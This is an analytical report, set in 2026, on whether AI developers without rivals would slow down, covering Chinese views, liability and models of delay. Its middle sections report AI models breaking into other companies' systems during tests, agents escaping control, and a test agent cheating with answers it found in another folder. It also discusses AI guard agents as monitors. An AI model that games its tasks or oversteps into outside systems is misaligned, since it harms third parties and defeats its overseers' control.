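Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. In March 2026, months before the American offers to slow down, he told the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing that AI research would gradually accelerate from that year, according to the news agency 财联社 in *月之暗面杨植麟* (2026). He divided the training of large models into three stages. In 2023 and 2024, developers relied on natural data and human labelling. In 2025, they relied on checkable tasks that people had selected. In the third stage, AI leads the research, according to 红星资本局's summary of the speech.

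Yang was making a forecast. Amodei makes nearly the same forecast and concludes that developers should slow down, so the forecast doesn't show whether Yang would accept an agreement.

His colleague Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, took questions in July after the launch of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The questions were about K3's technology and business, not a slowdown. Huang said he expects models to grow larger still and that Moonshot will keep releasing open weights (林, 2026, *新模型爆火，月之暗面首次回应模型蒸馏、暂停新客订阅等质疑*).

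Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, accused K3 of slowing AI down, calling it a decelerationist force because open models reduce the commercial returns on frontier models. He may be right, since investors may put less money into the next model if customers can soon get something almost as good for much less. But a leading company that expects rivals to catch up within weeks may hurry to release something better. Which effect is larger probably depends on how easily the leaders can still raise money.

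Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in late October. The evaluator ModelCompare estimated that the gap between Chinese and American AI had shrunk from three or four months to 31 days, according to 字母榜's *Kimi认错，杨植麟还是得学梁文锋* (2026). A week earlier, DeepSeek had released V4.1 Flash-1017, designed to balance performance, speed and output length rather than achieve the highest possible score. 字母榜 attributes this choice to the product philosophy of DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng and advises Moonshot's Yang Zhilin to learn from it.

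These releases don't show what either man thinks about a slowdown. Liang could sell an efficient model and still want AI to advance as fast as possible, and Yang could build the strongest model he can while hoping for an agreement to slow down, as Amodei did for years.

### Zhou Hongyi: a suspicious offer and a real danger

Zhou Hongyi founded the security company 360, which concentrates on AI agents and security and doesn't compete to build the largest models. In an interview that the technology outlet 钛媒体 published on 14 October as *周鸿祎谈AI* (2026), he addressed the American proposals directly, describing the American companies as "一边踩油门，一边喊刹车" (stepping on the accelerator while shouting for the brakes). He thinks they want rules strict enough to keep latecomers from catching up, and compared them to nuclear powers in a hurry to agree on non-proliferation. He also suspects that they want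 Washington to tighten sanctions and slow down China's open models.

But Zhou considers it certain that people will sometimes lose control of AI ("AI失控是一个确定性的事"), and thinks the question is how much harm this will do. If a pet mouse escapes, its owner loses a mouse, but an escaped tiger can kill someone. He doubts that today's failures would be very serious. Some people in China, he said, dismiss AI safety as "Star Wars 2.0", an American trick like the missile defence programme of the 1980s, which many believe lured the Soviet Union into wasteful spending. He finds this view reasonable but one-sided.

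Zhou's explanation resembles Hinton's, and he uses nearly the same example, an AI that a country asks to solve global warming. An agent needs a goal to be useful, and training with rewards makes it inclined to reach that goal by any means. In 360's internal tests, an agent that found the answers in another folder would use them to cheat. LeCun blames leaky sandboxes for such behaviour, but Zhou, who has spent twenty years in computer security, thinks every defence can fail.

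Zhou's remedy is for companies to assign other AI agents as guards, which would watch the working agents and could stop them at any time. His company, 360, sells AI defence systems, so Zhou, like Jensen Huang, would profit from his own advice.

It is hard to infer what Zhou would want in a world without rivals. His suspicion of American motives would no longer matter, and someone certain of losing control has a good reason to wait until the guards are ready. But he also believes only AI can fight AI, so he might want stronger guards as soon as possible. The research that produces them would also produce stronger agents to guard against.

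### Why chip controls coloured Beijing's answer

The Chinese government had answered Amodei long before the Hong Kong forum. On 14 September, two days after his first essay, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper good global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He asked all parties to promote AI's "open and inclusive development". 吴 and 曹 (2026) report in *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* that, in Chinese, he spoke of spreading various threat narratives (散播各种威胁叙事).

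Guo's "threat narrative" could mean the claim that AI is dangerous or that China is. He was responding to a weekend in which Amodei had made both claims. In the quoted remarks, Guo didn't say whether China would slow down if America did. In *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, Forlini (2026) thought both presidents seemed uninterested in the idea and perhaps even hostile to it. That was a sensible reading of the mood, but Guo's words alone don't rule out an agreement on other terms.

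Amodei's terms were unattractive to China because Beijing saw accepting an American lead as agreeing to stay behind. His essay urged the US government to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines out of China, and to act against smugglers and Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) notes in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He also wanted democratic countries to slow down only as far as they could without losing their lead over China, according to a Reuters report that 观察者网 relayed in *AI"踩不踩刹车"，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026). He reasoned that a comfortable lead would protect America if China broke an agreement, and would give American companies time to be careful.

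The payoff table at the start assumed the two developers were level when they agreed to slow down. Suppose instead that China starts behind, racing would let it catch up, and an agreement would keep it behind. If both countries race, China gets −3, as before. If both slow down, China avoids the danger but loses 3 from being behind, so it also gets −3 and gains nothing by signing.

Either of two changes would make the unequal agreement worthwhile for China. If it put the danger *d* above 2, it would prefer second place to a race. If it had no hope of catching up, it would lose the 3 whatever it did, so racing would be worth −6 and the agreement −3, and it should sign. This may be the best argument for combining an offer with chip controls, because effective controls would make racing look hopeless.

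In 2026, however, the gap appeared to narrow. In January, figures from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu warned that China had only a slim chance of catching up with the United States, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026). By March, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in Stanford University's AI Index, Hajdari writes, and in October ModelCompare estimated the gap at 31 days. These sources measure different things, and companies that want more money or chips have a reason to say they are behind. But the closer Chinese developers believe they are to the United States, the less they will like an agreement that stops them from catching up.

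Chip controls can also make Chinese models less safe. Hajdari cites industry observers who say that many Chinese developers lack the computing power for extensive safety training and have concentrated on raw capability. If they are right, the controls let China train fewer dangerous models but make each one more dangerous. The shortage also gives the two countries something to trade, since America could supply computing power for safety work if it could check how China used it.

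The Chinese government also had its own plan to promote. In July, Xi had opened a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai with 29 founding members, none of them a major Western democracy. DigiChina's *Forum* describes the conference where he spoke as a crucial opportunity for Beijing to offer a different model of global AI development. Guo's phrase about openness fits that model, in which American companies don't set the rules.

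### The suspicion of a permanent American lead

The Global Times, a state-owned newspaper, went much further than Guo. That week it published several articles in which Chinese analysts accused the American companies of using safety to stay ahead. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, called the proposal a way to turn short-term leads into "lasting institutional barriers", according to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026). Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that tests and audits would cost newcomers more than established companies, and so would slow competitors more than the leaders.

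Liu's argument makes economic sense. If an audit costs $50 million, it takes 5% of a $1 billion research budget but half of a $100 million one. But it applies better to start-ups than to China as a whole, because Alibaba can afford audits as easily as most American developers. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, was also suspicious of the proposal and called it regulatory capture, meaning that an industry obtains rules that protect it from competition.

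The newspaper also argued that Anthropic would have slowed down if it believed in doing so, but was instead preparing to sell shares and buying computing power worth tens of billions of dollars. That was a fair point in September, but Anthropic answered part of it in November by postponing a training run.

In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), Chinese experts said that Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused had the same aim, to contain China. This theory is hard to test because it fits both support for a slowdown and opposition to one. Amodei could test it by offering a slowdown that didn't require China to stay behind, but he is unlikely to, because he thinks a Chinese lead would be a grave danger.

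### Which reasons need a rival

Suspicion of an American lead and the wish to catch up are both forms of race pressure on the side that is behind. A Chinese developer with no competitors would have nobody to catch and no reason to fear a trap. These motives explain why Chinese leaders might refuse an agreement, but they are little evidence of how fast those leaders would develop AI without rivals.

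Gao's main reason is different. His phrase recalls Deng Xiaoping's saying that development is the hard truth (发展才是硬道理), which Chinese officials have repeated since 1992. People in this tradition often regard a lack of development as a danger in itself. Part of that danger comes from other countries, which can bully a poor country more easily. But even without rivals, a country would still have an ageing population to look after and diseases to cure. Gao didn't spell out this argument in his reported remarks, so it is only a likely reading of them.

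Even without rivals, he would also still prefer restricting risky systems to slowing research, because that preference concerns what regulators should do at home. He added that cooperation would speed up AI progress and conflict would hurt both sides. If he believes that, he might expect AI to advance faster after the race ended, as researchers shared their results and stopped repeating each other's work, whereas Amodei hopes it would advance more slowly.

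Another Chinese aim, spreading AI through the economy, is easier to combine with a slowdown. At Davos in January, Gong said the government's AI Plus plan stresses this over the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work. The plan aims for AI agents to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, according to dig.watch's *China's AI+ Economy* (2026). A government that mainly wanted widespread use could promote today's models while developers trained new ones more slowly, whether or not rivals also slowed down. Moonshot's plans for ever larger models suggest that companies may have other aims.

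Some of the Global Times' own experts said that no winner can escape AI's risks, as Chen (2026) reports in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*. They were urging Washington to cooperate, but their reason for caution would also apply to a sole developer. If they are right, any country that won the race, including China, would still have to decide how much danger to accept from its own systems.

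### Scientists who want limits

The emphasis of Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is almost the opposite of Gao's. At a forum in Singapore on 24 September, he said it was short-sighted to treat technology on which humanity's safety depends as a zero-sum contest. He wants countries to coordinate and supervise AI across borders, according to 中华网's *专家称AI安全投入远远不够* (2026). He thinks safety research gets far too little money, and that more effort should go into testing models than into extending what they can do.

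This could become a slowdown, though he didn't call it one. If a developer uses 90% of its computing power for new capabilities and 10% for safety, then moves to an even split, it cuts the share for capabilities by almost half. Unless its total computing power grows quickly, the next model will probably arrive later.

In 2024, Zhang and other scientists signed a statement in Beijing that set five red lines for AI. It ruled out systems that copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, help people make weapons, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive their makers. After the Hugging Face break-in, Zhang worried that AI might already have crossed some of these lines. Gao's exception for systems that exceed their design limits is similar to these red lines, so if Zhang is right, Gao may already have grounds to support some restrictions.

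Zhang worries most about a system that causes harm while carrying out its task, even though nobody designed or used it with bad intentions. That danger doesn't depend on competition, which suggests he would want a sole developer to be cautious too. Unlike LeCun and Moonshot, he also thinks open-weight models are easier to misuse than closed ones.

Other Chinese supporters of limits are well connected to the government, including Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Both have prominent roles in the China AI Safety and Development Association, as does Xue Lan, the moderator in Hong Kong, who advises China's State Council. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the association as a formal platform for experts like these. In 2024, Yao and Xue wrote in *Science*, with Bengio, Hinton and others, that governments should be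 ready to halt the development of exceptionally capable models that show worrying abilities. That is a stronger measure than any Amodei asked for in September.

At least one Chinese company has also promised to stop in some circumstances. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments along with fifteen other companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Each agreed to define levels of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below those levels. Zhipu's promise doesn't depend on what its rivals do, or on whether it has any. But the company sets the levels itself, and a leader who believes that development comes first can set them high.

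## Whether customers and liability would restrain a company without rivals

Zhipu's promise to stop will hold only as long as its leaders want to keep it. Zuckerberg and Huang rely instead on customers and courts to keep a company careful. If a company has no competitors, a court can still fine it, but its customers can't switch to another provider.

### Customers who cannot switch

Suppose an AI assistant costs $20 a month and has 100 million users, bringing in $2 billion a month. The company discovers a fault that makes the assistant worth $5 a month less to each user. If a rival sells an equally good assistant without the fault at the same price, every user has a reason to leave, and the company could lose all $2 billion in monthly revenue.

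A monopolist would lose much less. Suppose the most that each of 200 million people would pay for an assistant ranges evenly from nothing to $40 a month, so half of them buy it at $20. The fault lowers what each person would pay by $5. The company's best response is to cut the price to $17.50, which keeps 87.5 million users and about $1.53 billion a month. The fault costs it about $470 million a month, less than a quarter of what it could lose with a rival.

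A monopolist still has some reason to fix a safety fault in its assistant. Users can buy less, give the assistant fewer passwords or keep an older version. They can also run open-weight models they have already downloaded, which they would keep after any merger, although these become less useful as newer models improve. But without a competing product for comparison, users may not realise how much safer the assistant could be.

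A company without rivals also loses less by waiting, because nobody takes its customers in the meantime. Which effect matters more depends on the leader. In the payoff table from the start of this report, speed brings a benefit *b* of 1 and getting ahead brings a gain *g* of 3. If a leader puts the danger *d* at only 0.2 and has rivals, a penalty *c* of 4 from customers would hold him back, because it would cancel everything he gained by racing. Without rivals, he would slow down only if the penalty were above 0.8. If the penalty of 4 shrank in the same proportion as the assistant company's loss, it would be about 0.94, which is just enough to restrain him, and he would race if users minded the fault a little less. A leader who puts the danger at 2 would slow down alone even if customers imposed no penalty.

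Customers who can leave don't always do so. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs, which sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleges that minors became addicted to ChatGPT. If that is true, the product's addictiveness kept them using it even though other chatbots were available. Florida blames this and other harms on OpenAI's wish to win "the AI arms race". If the state is right about the cause, a company without rivals might treat its users better.

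Meta delayed its Muse agent even though rivals could use those months to win customers. Without rivals, Meta would have lost less by waiting, but also less by launching a faulty agent, so the delay doesn't show whether it would still have waited.

### Harm to people who are not customers

In economics, an external cost is one that falls on someone other than the buyer or seller. If smoke from a factory dirties the neighbours' washing, the factory's customers don't pay to wash it again and may never hear about the damage. Some customers will avoid a company that hurts strangers, but most people react more strongly to a product that hurts them.

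Meta caused harm of this kind in 2026, when one of its models, Muse Spark, broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Meta confirmed the break-in on 5 August and said that Irregular, an independent company it uses for testing, had set up the test wrongly and accidentally given the model internet access. The model then exploited a security weakness. The Information, which broke the story, said the model had also changed the other company's internal system, according to *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026), a CNN report carried by ABC7 San Francisco.

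Irregular said the same fault had let Anthropic's models hack three organisations. It also said that Meta's model hadn't escaped from a sandbox and that the attack wasn't sophisticated, and it promised to publish advice on running such tests safely. According to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*, this was the third such disclosure within weeks.

Customers don't seem to have punished Meta much. It launched Muse about a month later, and people took it up quickly. Some may not have heard about the break-in, and others may reasonably have thought it had little bearing on the safety of an agent on their own phone. Even with several strong competitors, Meta apparently lost few users after harming an outsider. A monopolist would have even less to fear from its customers after a similar accident.

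The incident also complicates Zuckerberg's advice that each developer simply use independent evaluators, because Meta did use one and the evaluator's mistake caused the accident. Anthropic had the same problem, so a shared standard for setting up tests might have protected both companies. A sole developer could adopt such a standard without needing anyone's agreement, but it would have no competitor whose accident could alert it to its own mistake.

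Customers have the least influence over models that a company uses only internally. In a letter to the US Senate dated 16 September (ARI, 2026), the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations complained that neither the public nor lawmakers had any meaningful insight into what unreleased models could do. A monopolist could keep its best model to itself for as long as it liked, whereas competition gives developers a reason to release a good model fairly soon, and outsiders can then examine it.

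### Harm larger than the company

Liability can correct for external costs. A company that must pay for all the harm it causes has as much financial reason to prevent that harm as the victims do. This works whether or not the company has rivals, so liability is the more promising half of Zuckerberg and Huang's argument.

Liability stops working when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for. The company will then take too little care, because it can ignore the part of the harm that it would never have to pay for. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem.

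Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $50 trillion of harm, a little less than half of what the world produces in a year. The expected harm is $500 billion. But the firm can't pay more than it is worth, so its expected liability is at most 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, which is two cents per dollar of expected harm.

Suppose that a six-month delay would cost the firm $20 billion and halve the risk. The delay would prevent $250 billion of expected harm but save the firm at most $5 billion in expected payments, so a firm that considered only money would not wait. Such a firm would also gain nothing from a plan that limited the damage to $10 trillion, because it would be bankrupt either way.

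Consolidation could give a firm more reason to wait. If five such firms merged into one worth $5 trillion, the merged firm would have more to lose, and the same delay would save it up to $25 billion. If the delay still cost $20 billion, the firm would wait. The delay might cost more, because it would hold up five times as much business, or less, because the firm would lose no customers to rivals. But even a $5 trillion firm could pay for at most 10% of a $50 trillion disaster.

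The people who run the firm would suffer in such a disaster too, and that may worry them more than any lawsuit. But a leader who thinks there is no chance of a disaster fears neither, however strict the law is. Huang puts the chance that AI will end the world by 2030 at 0%, so liability for that outcome can hardly affect his decisions. Liability for smaller accidents that he considers possible could still make him careful about those.

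### What the law could do in late 2026

California is testing how far existing law goes. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, which he called "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. He accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, which means interfering with rights that a whole community shares.

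The financial penalty could be tiny or huge for OpenAI, depending on how a court counts violations. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business. The complaint says that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. If it instead counted each person OpenAI had misled, and there were 10 million of them, the total would be $50 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made from the alleged violations.

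Bonta's request for a court order matters more for a company without rivals. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he wants a judge to make OpenAI change how it works. Such an order partly avoids the judgment-proof problem, because a company can obey an order to test its models safely no matter how few assets it has, and a judge can give the order before a larger disaster happens. But a judge might hesitate to halt the work of a company that supplied all the advanced AI used by hospitals, banks and the government. OpenAI doesn't raise that worry, because its customers could switch to a rival.

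OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. Courts often judge whether a company was careless partly by what others in its industry do, though they can find a whole industry careless. A sole developer couldn't defend itself by citing equally careless competitors, but without a more careful competitor to cite, its victims would find it harder to prove that a safer method was practical.

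Liability also requires somebody to find out what happened. The complaint alleges OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80 or more incidents. If that is correct, and no victim or prosecutor could have learned of the others, the company faced possible claims over about a third of the incidents. On 9 October the White House's AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately or face unspecified consequences. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the warning followed a breach by Anthropic.

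The Trump administration shares much of Huang's confidence in existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former adviser David Sacks think liability would work better than new rules. The legal experts Eastland consulted were less sure that current law is strong enough. There are few precedents for deciding who must pay when an agent goes rogue, or how careful its developer has to be. A developer can also blame the customer who gave the agent its instructions. If there were only one developer, victims would know whose model it was, but they would still have to settle how much of the blame belonged to the user.

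Members of Congress have proposed making the law clearer. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking by their agents. The bill's supporters say this would give companies more incentive to prevent such attacks (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

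Criminal law helps because an executive can go to prison even if the company can't pay. Florida is similarly asking a court to hold Altman personally liable. Personal liability matters to whoever decides when to train the next model, but no individual could pay for a disaster that bankrupts a trillion-dollar company.

The draft SAFE AI Act contains the most ambitious liability clause. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Under such a clause, the company that Muse Spark broke into could probably claim damages from Meta, even though Irregular made the mistake. Most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim considers far too long given how quickly AI is advancing.

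The act's sponsors would not rely on liability alone. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," said Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office. The sponsors would also put government evaluators inside the companies, let the Commerce Secretary block dangerous models, and let a federal testing centre limit how fast capabilities grow. These powers would apply equally to a monopolist, regardless of its assets or its leader's opinion of the danger.

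### Auditors with only one client

Outside auditors could help customers and courts by finding problems that neither can see. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Meta and Nvidia, had agreed to hire auditors by 31 December. Hashim and colleagues note that the White House task force set the deadline. This put into practice the voluntary commitments that Zuckerberg had helped write in September.

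The agreement shows that companies with rivals will accept outside checks if their competitors accept them at the same time. It supports Zuckerberg's position less than it may seem to, because he had argued that each company could hire evaluators by itself, while this group promised to do so together, by a date the government had chosen. The deadline hasn't passed, so nobody knows how much the auditors will be allowed to see or whether a bad report would delay a model.

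A sole developer could also hire auditors, but they would find it harder to stay independent. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had many clients, yet it approved misleading accounts from the energy company Enron, which paid it $52 million in 2000. A frontier AI auditor that offended the only developer would have no other developer to audit. A government could solve this by choosing and paying the auditors itself, but that goes beyond what the companies have promised. ARI and its co-signatories made a similar complaint about earlier voluntary commitments, which they said "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

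### Where financial pressure has made people safer

Liability has improved safety in some fields. In the mid-1980s, American anaesthetists paid very high malpractice insurance premiums. Their professional society studied insurers' records of past claims and found that many patients had been harmed because nobody noticed they were getting too little oxygen. In 1986 the society adopted standards for monitoring patients during operations. Deaths and premiums both fell, though better monitors were also becoming available.

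This is good evidence that the threat of lawsuits can make a whole profession more careful. But the anaesthetists had many separate accidents to learn from, each small enough for an insurer to pay for. A developer whose first serious accident is a catastrophe can't learn that way. The example also supports more coordination than Zuckerberg favours, since the anaesthetists responded by agreeing on common standards even though each could have bought better equipment alone.

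Insurance could also restrain a leader who sees no danger. If the law required developers to buy it, the insurer would base the premium on its own estimate of the risk, however confident the leader was. It could charge less for better sandboxes or slower deployment. This would work on a monopolist too, as long as insurers were willing to sell the policy.

Many insurers are retreating from AI risks, as Allen (2026) described in September in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. He thinks better insurance would speed up the use of AI, because businesses would feel safer adopting it. Insurers can't cover the largest disasters in any case. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had roughly $700 billion in capital in 2025, a small fraction of the $50 trillion in the example. In 1957, when insurers wouldn't cover the full cost of a nuclear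 accident, the US Congress capped the industry's liability so that companies would build power stations anyway. A government that depended on a single AI developer might be tempted to cap that developer's liability too.

A company without much competition may be more careful, and there is some evidence for this from banking. The economist Michael Keeley found in 1990 that American banks with more market power held more capital and appeared to take fewer risks. He argued that a bank with a very profitable business has more to lose by failing. Later research on other banks has had mixed results. A sole AI developer would probably be extremely profitable, so it might protect its position in the same way, provided its leader believed that going too fast could destroy it.

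Japan's electricity companies come closer to being monopolists under strict liability. Households had to buy power from their regional company until 2016, and the law made nuclear plant operators liable without limit for accidents. In 2008, engineers at Tokyo Electric Power calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could hit the company's Fukushima Daiichi plant. The company asked for further study and built no new sea wall. A tsunami of about that height struck in March 2011, and three reactors melted down. The damage was far more than the company could pay, so the government financed the compensation and took control of the company in 2012.

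Tohoku Electric, which ran the Onagawa plant closer to the earthquake, was also a regional monopoly with the same unlimited liability. But it had built Onagawa almost 15 metres above the sea, partly because Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice president, had insisted on preparing for a very large tsunami. The water stopped just short of the main buildings, and the reactors shut down safely.

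## When a developer without rivals would still choose speed

Like the managers of the two Japanese electricity companies, the leader of a sole AI developer would have to judge a danger for himself. He would also have to weigh it against the good that advanced AI might do. Even if he cared nothing about profit or fame and wanted only to save as many lives as possible, he could reasonably decide to hurry, because people die every day of diseases that AI might cure.

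### The break-even point

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, a share *m* of 0.73%. In a simple model that counts only people alive today, advanced AI would end all deaths as soon as a company launched it, but launching it now carries a chance *q* of a catastrophe that kills everyone. Waiting a year would lower that chance by an amount *d* (different from the danger *d* in the payoff table).

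If the company launches now, the expected share of people who survive is 1 − *q*. If it waits, a share *m* dies in the meantime, and everyone else then faces the lower risk *q* − *d*. The expected share of survivors is (1 − *m*)(1 − *q* + *d*). So waiting saves lives when

(1 − *m*)(1 − *q* + *d*) > 1 − *q*

which rearranges to

*d* > *m*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *m*)

At a risk of 10%, waiting a year leaves more survivors only if safety research cuts the risk by more than about 0.66 percentage points. Launching now would leave 7.38 billion survivors on average. If the research cuts the risk to 8%, waiting would leave 7.49 billion, about 109 million more. If it cuts the risk only to 9.5%, waiting would leave about 13 million fewer than launching now.

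At a risk of 0.1%, the threshold is 0.74 percentage points, more than seven times the whole risk. A year's delay would then lead to more deaths than it prevented, even if it made AI perfectly safe. The same is true whenever *q* is below *m*. Shorter delays lead to fewer deaths, but even a six-week delay would save lives on balance only if it removed more than four-fifths of a 0.1% risk.

A leader who waits a year then faces the same choice again. If research lowers the risk by a fifth each year, from 10% to 8% to 6.4% and so on, he should wait five years. A sixth year would lower the risk by less than the threshold, so he should launch after the fifth, when the chance of killing everyone is still 3.3%. By this reasoning, even a patient and benevolent monopolist would take a risk that would horrify many people.

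Actual delays have been much shorter. Lifland's group estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay postponed dangerous capabilities by roughly three days. If it also postponed the end of all deaths by three days, about half a million more people would die. Lowering a 10% risk by about 0.005 percentage points would offset those deaths.

### What the numbers leave out

Assuming that AI would immediately end all deaths overstates the harm of delay. New medicines need trials and factories, and some people would get them years before others. If AI prevented only half of all deaths, the threshold would fall by half, to about 0.33 points. A company can also keep selling its existing models to medical researchers while it holds back the next one, so some of the benefits would arrive during the wait.

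Other omissions make delay look safer than it is. While the company waits, a war or an engineered pandemic could kill many people, and a more advanced AI might have helped to prevent it. Existing AI systems can also do harm during the delay. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats the danger from existing systems separately from the danger of further development. During a pause, existing systems remain dangerous, but no new steps add to the danger, and researchers learn things that make later steps safer. A month of delay is worthwhile when that learning reduces future danger by more than the danger existing systems pose during the month.

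In one worked example, a 12-month pause lowers the chance of a catastrophe from about 75% to 40%. That 35-point fall is nearly 200 times the threshold that applies when the risk is 75%. The example illustrates the reasoning and is not a measurement. Researchers can count deaths fairly accurately, but estimates of *q* and *d* are mostly judgement.

### People who have not been born yet

A catastrophe that killed everyone would also prevent all later generations from existing. Let *F* be the number of future people who would live only if humanity survived, as a multiple of today's population, and suppose each of them counts as much as a person alive now. A year's delay costs as many lives as before, but a catastrophe costs far more. The threshold becomes

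*d* > *m*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *m* + *F*)

If *F* is 99, or about 800 billion people, the threshold at a risk of 10% falls to 0.0066 percentage points, a hundredth of what it was. At a risk of 0.1%, it falls to 0.0073 points, so a year's delay that cut the risk to 0.09% would now be worthwhile.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument on a much larger scale in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. He estimated that each second of delay in colonising our part of the universe could lose at least 100 trillion potential human lives. He still concluded that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should care about safety much more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a year's delay loses only a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. He thought that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more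 than 10 million years.

Not everyone accepts this as a reason to slow AI down. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* disputes the view that AI needs a different kind of analysis from housing policy or medicine. *A counterargument to the argument of astronomical waste* argues that even utilitarians should not give astronomical weight to preventing extinction. Many philosophers also doubt that failing to create a happy person harms anyone.

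The philosopher David Thorstad objects on more mathematical grounds. If humanity faces a serious risk of extinction in every century, then even if it survives this one, it probably won't last long enough to fill the universe. With a 20% risk per century, for example, humanity can expect to last about five more. At today's birth rate, that means about 65 billion future people, or eight times the present population. The threshold at a 10% risk is then about 0.07 points, far above Bostrom's but only about a ninth of the figure for people alive now. Defenders of Bostrom's argument reply that the danger may fall permanently once humanity survives the present period.

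### Bostrom's case for launching sooner

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom considered only the interests of people alive now. He compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and put the toll of doing without it at 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year.

His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. That gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

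Few people propose never building superintelligence, so his calculations about waiting are more useful. They depend on the risk today and on how fast safety research reduces it. These are some of the waits he found best:

| Risk if launched today | Research cuts the risk by 10% a year | Research cuts the risk by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 5% | Launch at once | About 7 months |
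| 20% | About 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

The waits are short partly because Bostrom chose a high death rate. He set it at 2.5% a year to get a life expectancy of 40 years from a constant rate. That is more than three times the rate implied by his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day. With his rate, a year's delay at a 10% risk must cut the risk by about 2.3 percentage points to be worthwhile, instead of 0.66, so a cut to 8% would not be enough.

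The choice of death rate can change the best launch time by more than ten years. In Bostrom's formula, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (*m* − *m*₁) / (*m* + *r*), where *m*₁ is the death rate after a successful launch and *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 20% and research cuts it by 10% a year, Bostrom's death rate gives a launch after eight months, at a risk of about 19%. A death rate of 0.73% gives a launch after nearly 12 years, at a risk of about 6%. The actual wait would be somewhat shorter than that, because the people alive now will die at a higher rate as they age, but 0.73% is much closer to their actual death rate over the first few years.

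Bostrom also thinks the timing of a pause matters. He expects safety work to progress especially fast in the first weeks or months of a pause that begins once researchers have the actual system, because they can test it directly and use it to help with the work. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the technology quickly and pausing briefly before its full release. When he adds safety tests to his model, the best plan is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. Zuckerberg and Huang could accept most of this advice, but Amodei wants to slow down earlier.

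Bostrom takes seriously the possibility that a company without rivals would go too slowly. He likes the idea of a leading company using up its lead on extra precautions, partly because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. A sole developer's pause would have no such limit. He warns that if the people in charge were always fairly young and healthy, each new group of them might have good personal reasons to wait a few more decades. Competition would probably prevent endless delay, but he considers that danger greater with a single dominant developer.

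### Objections to counting only the living

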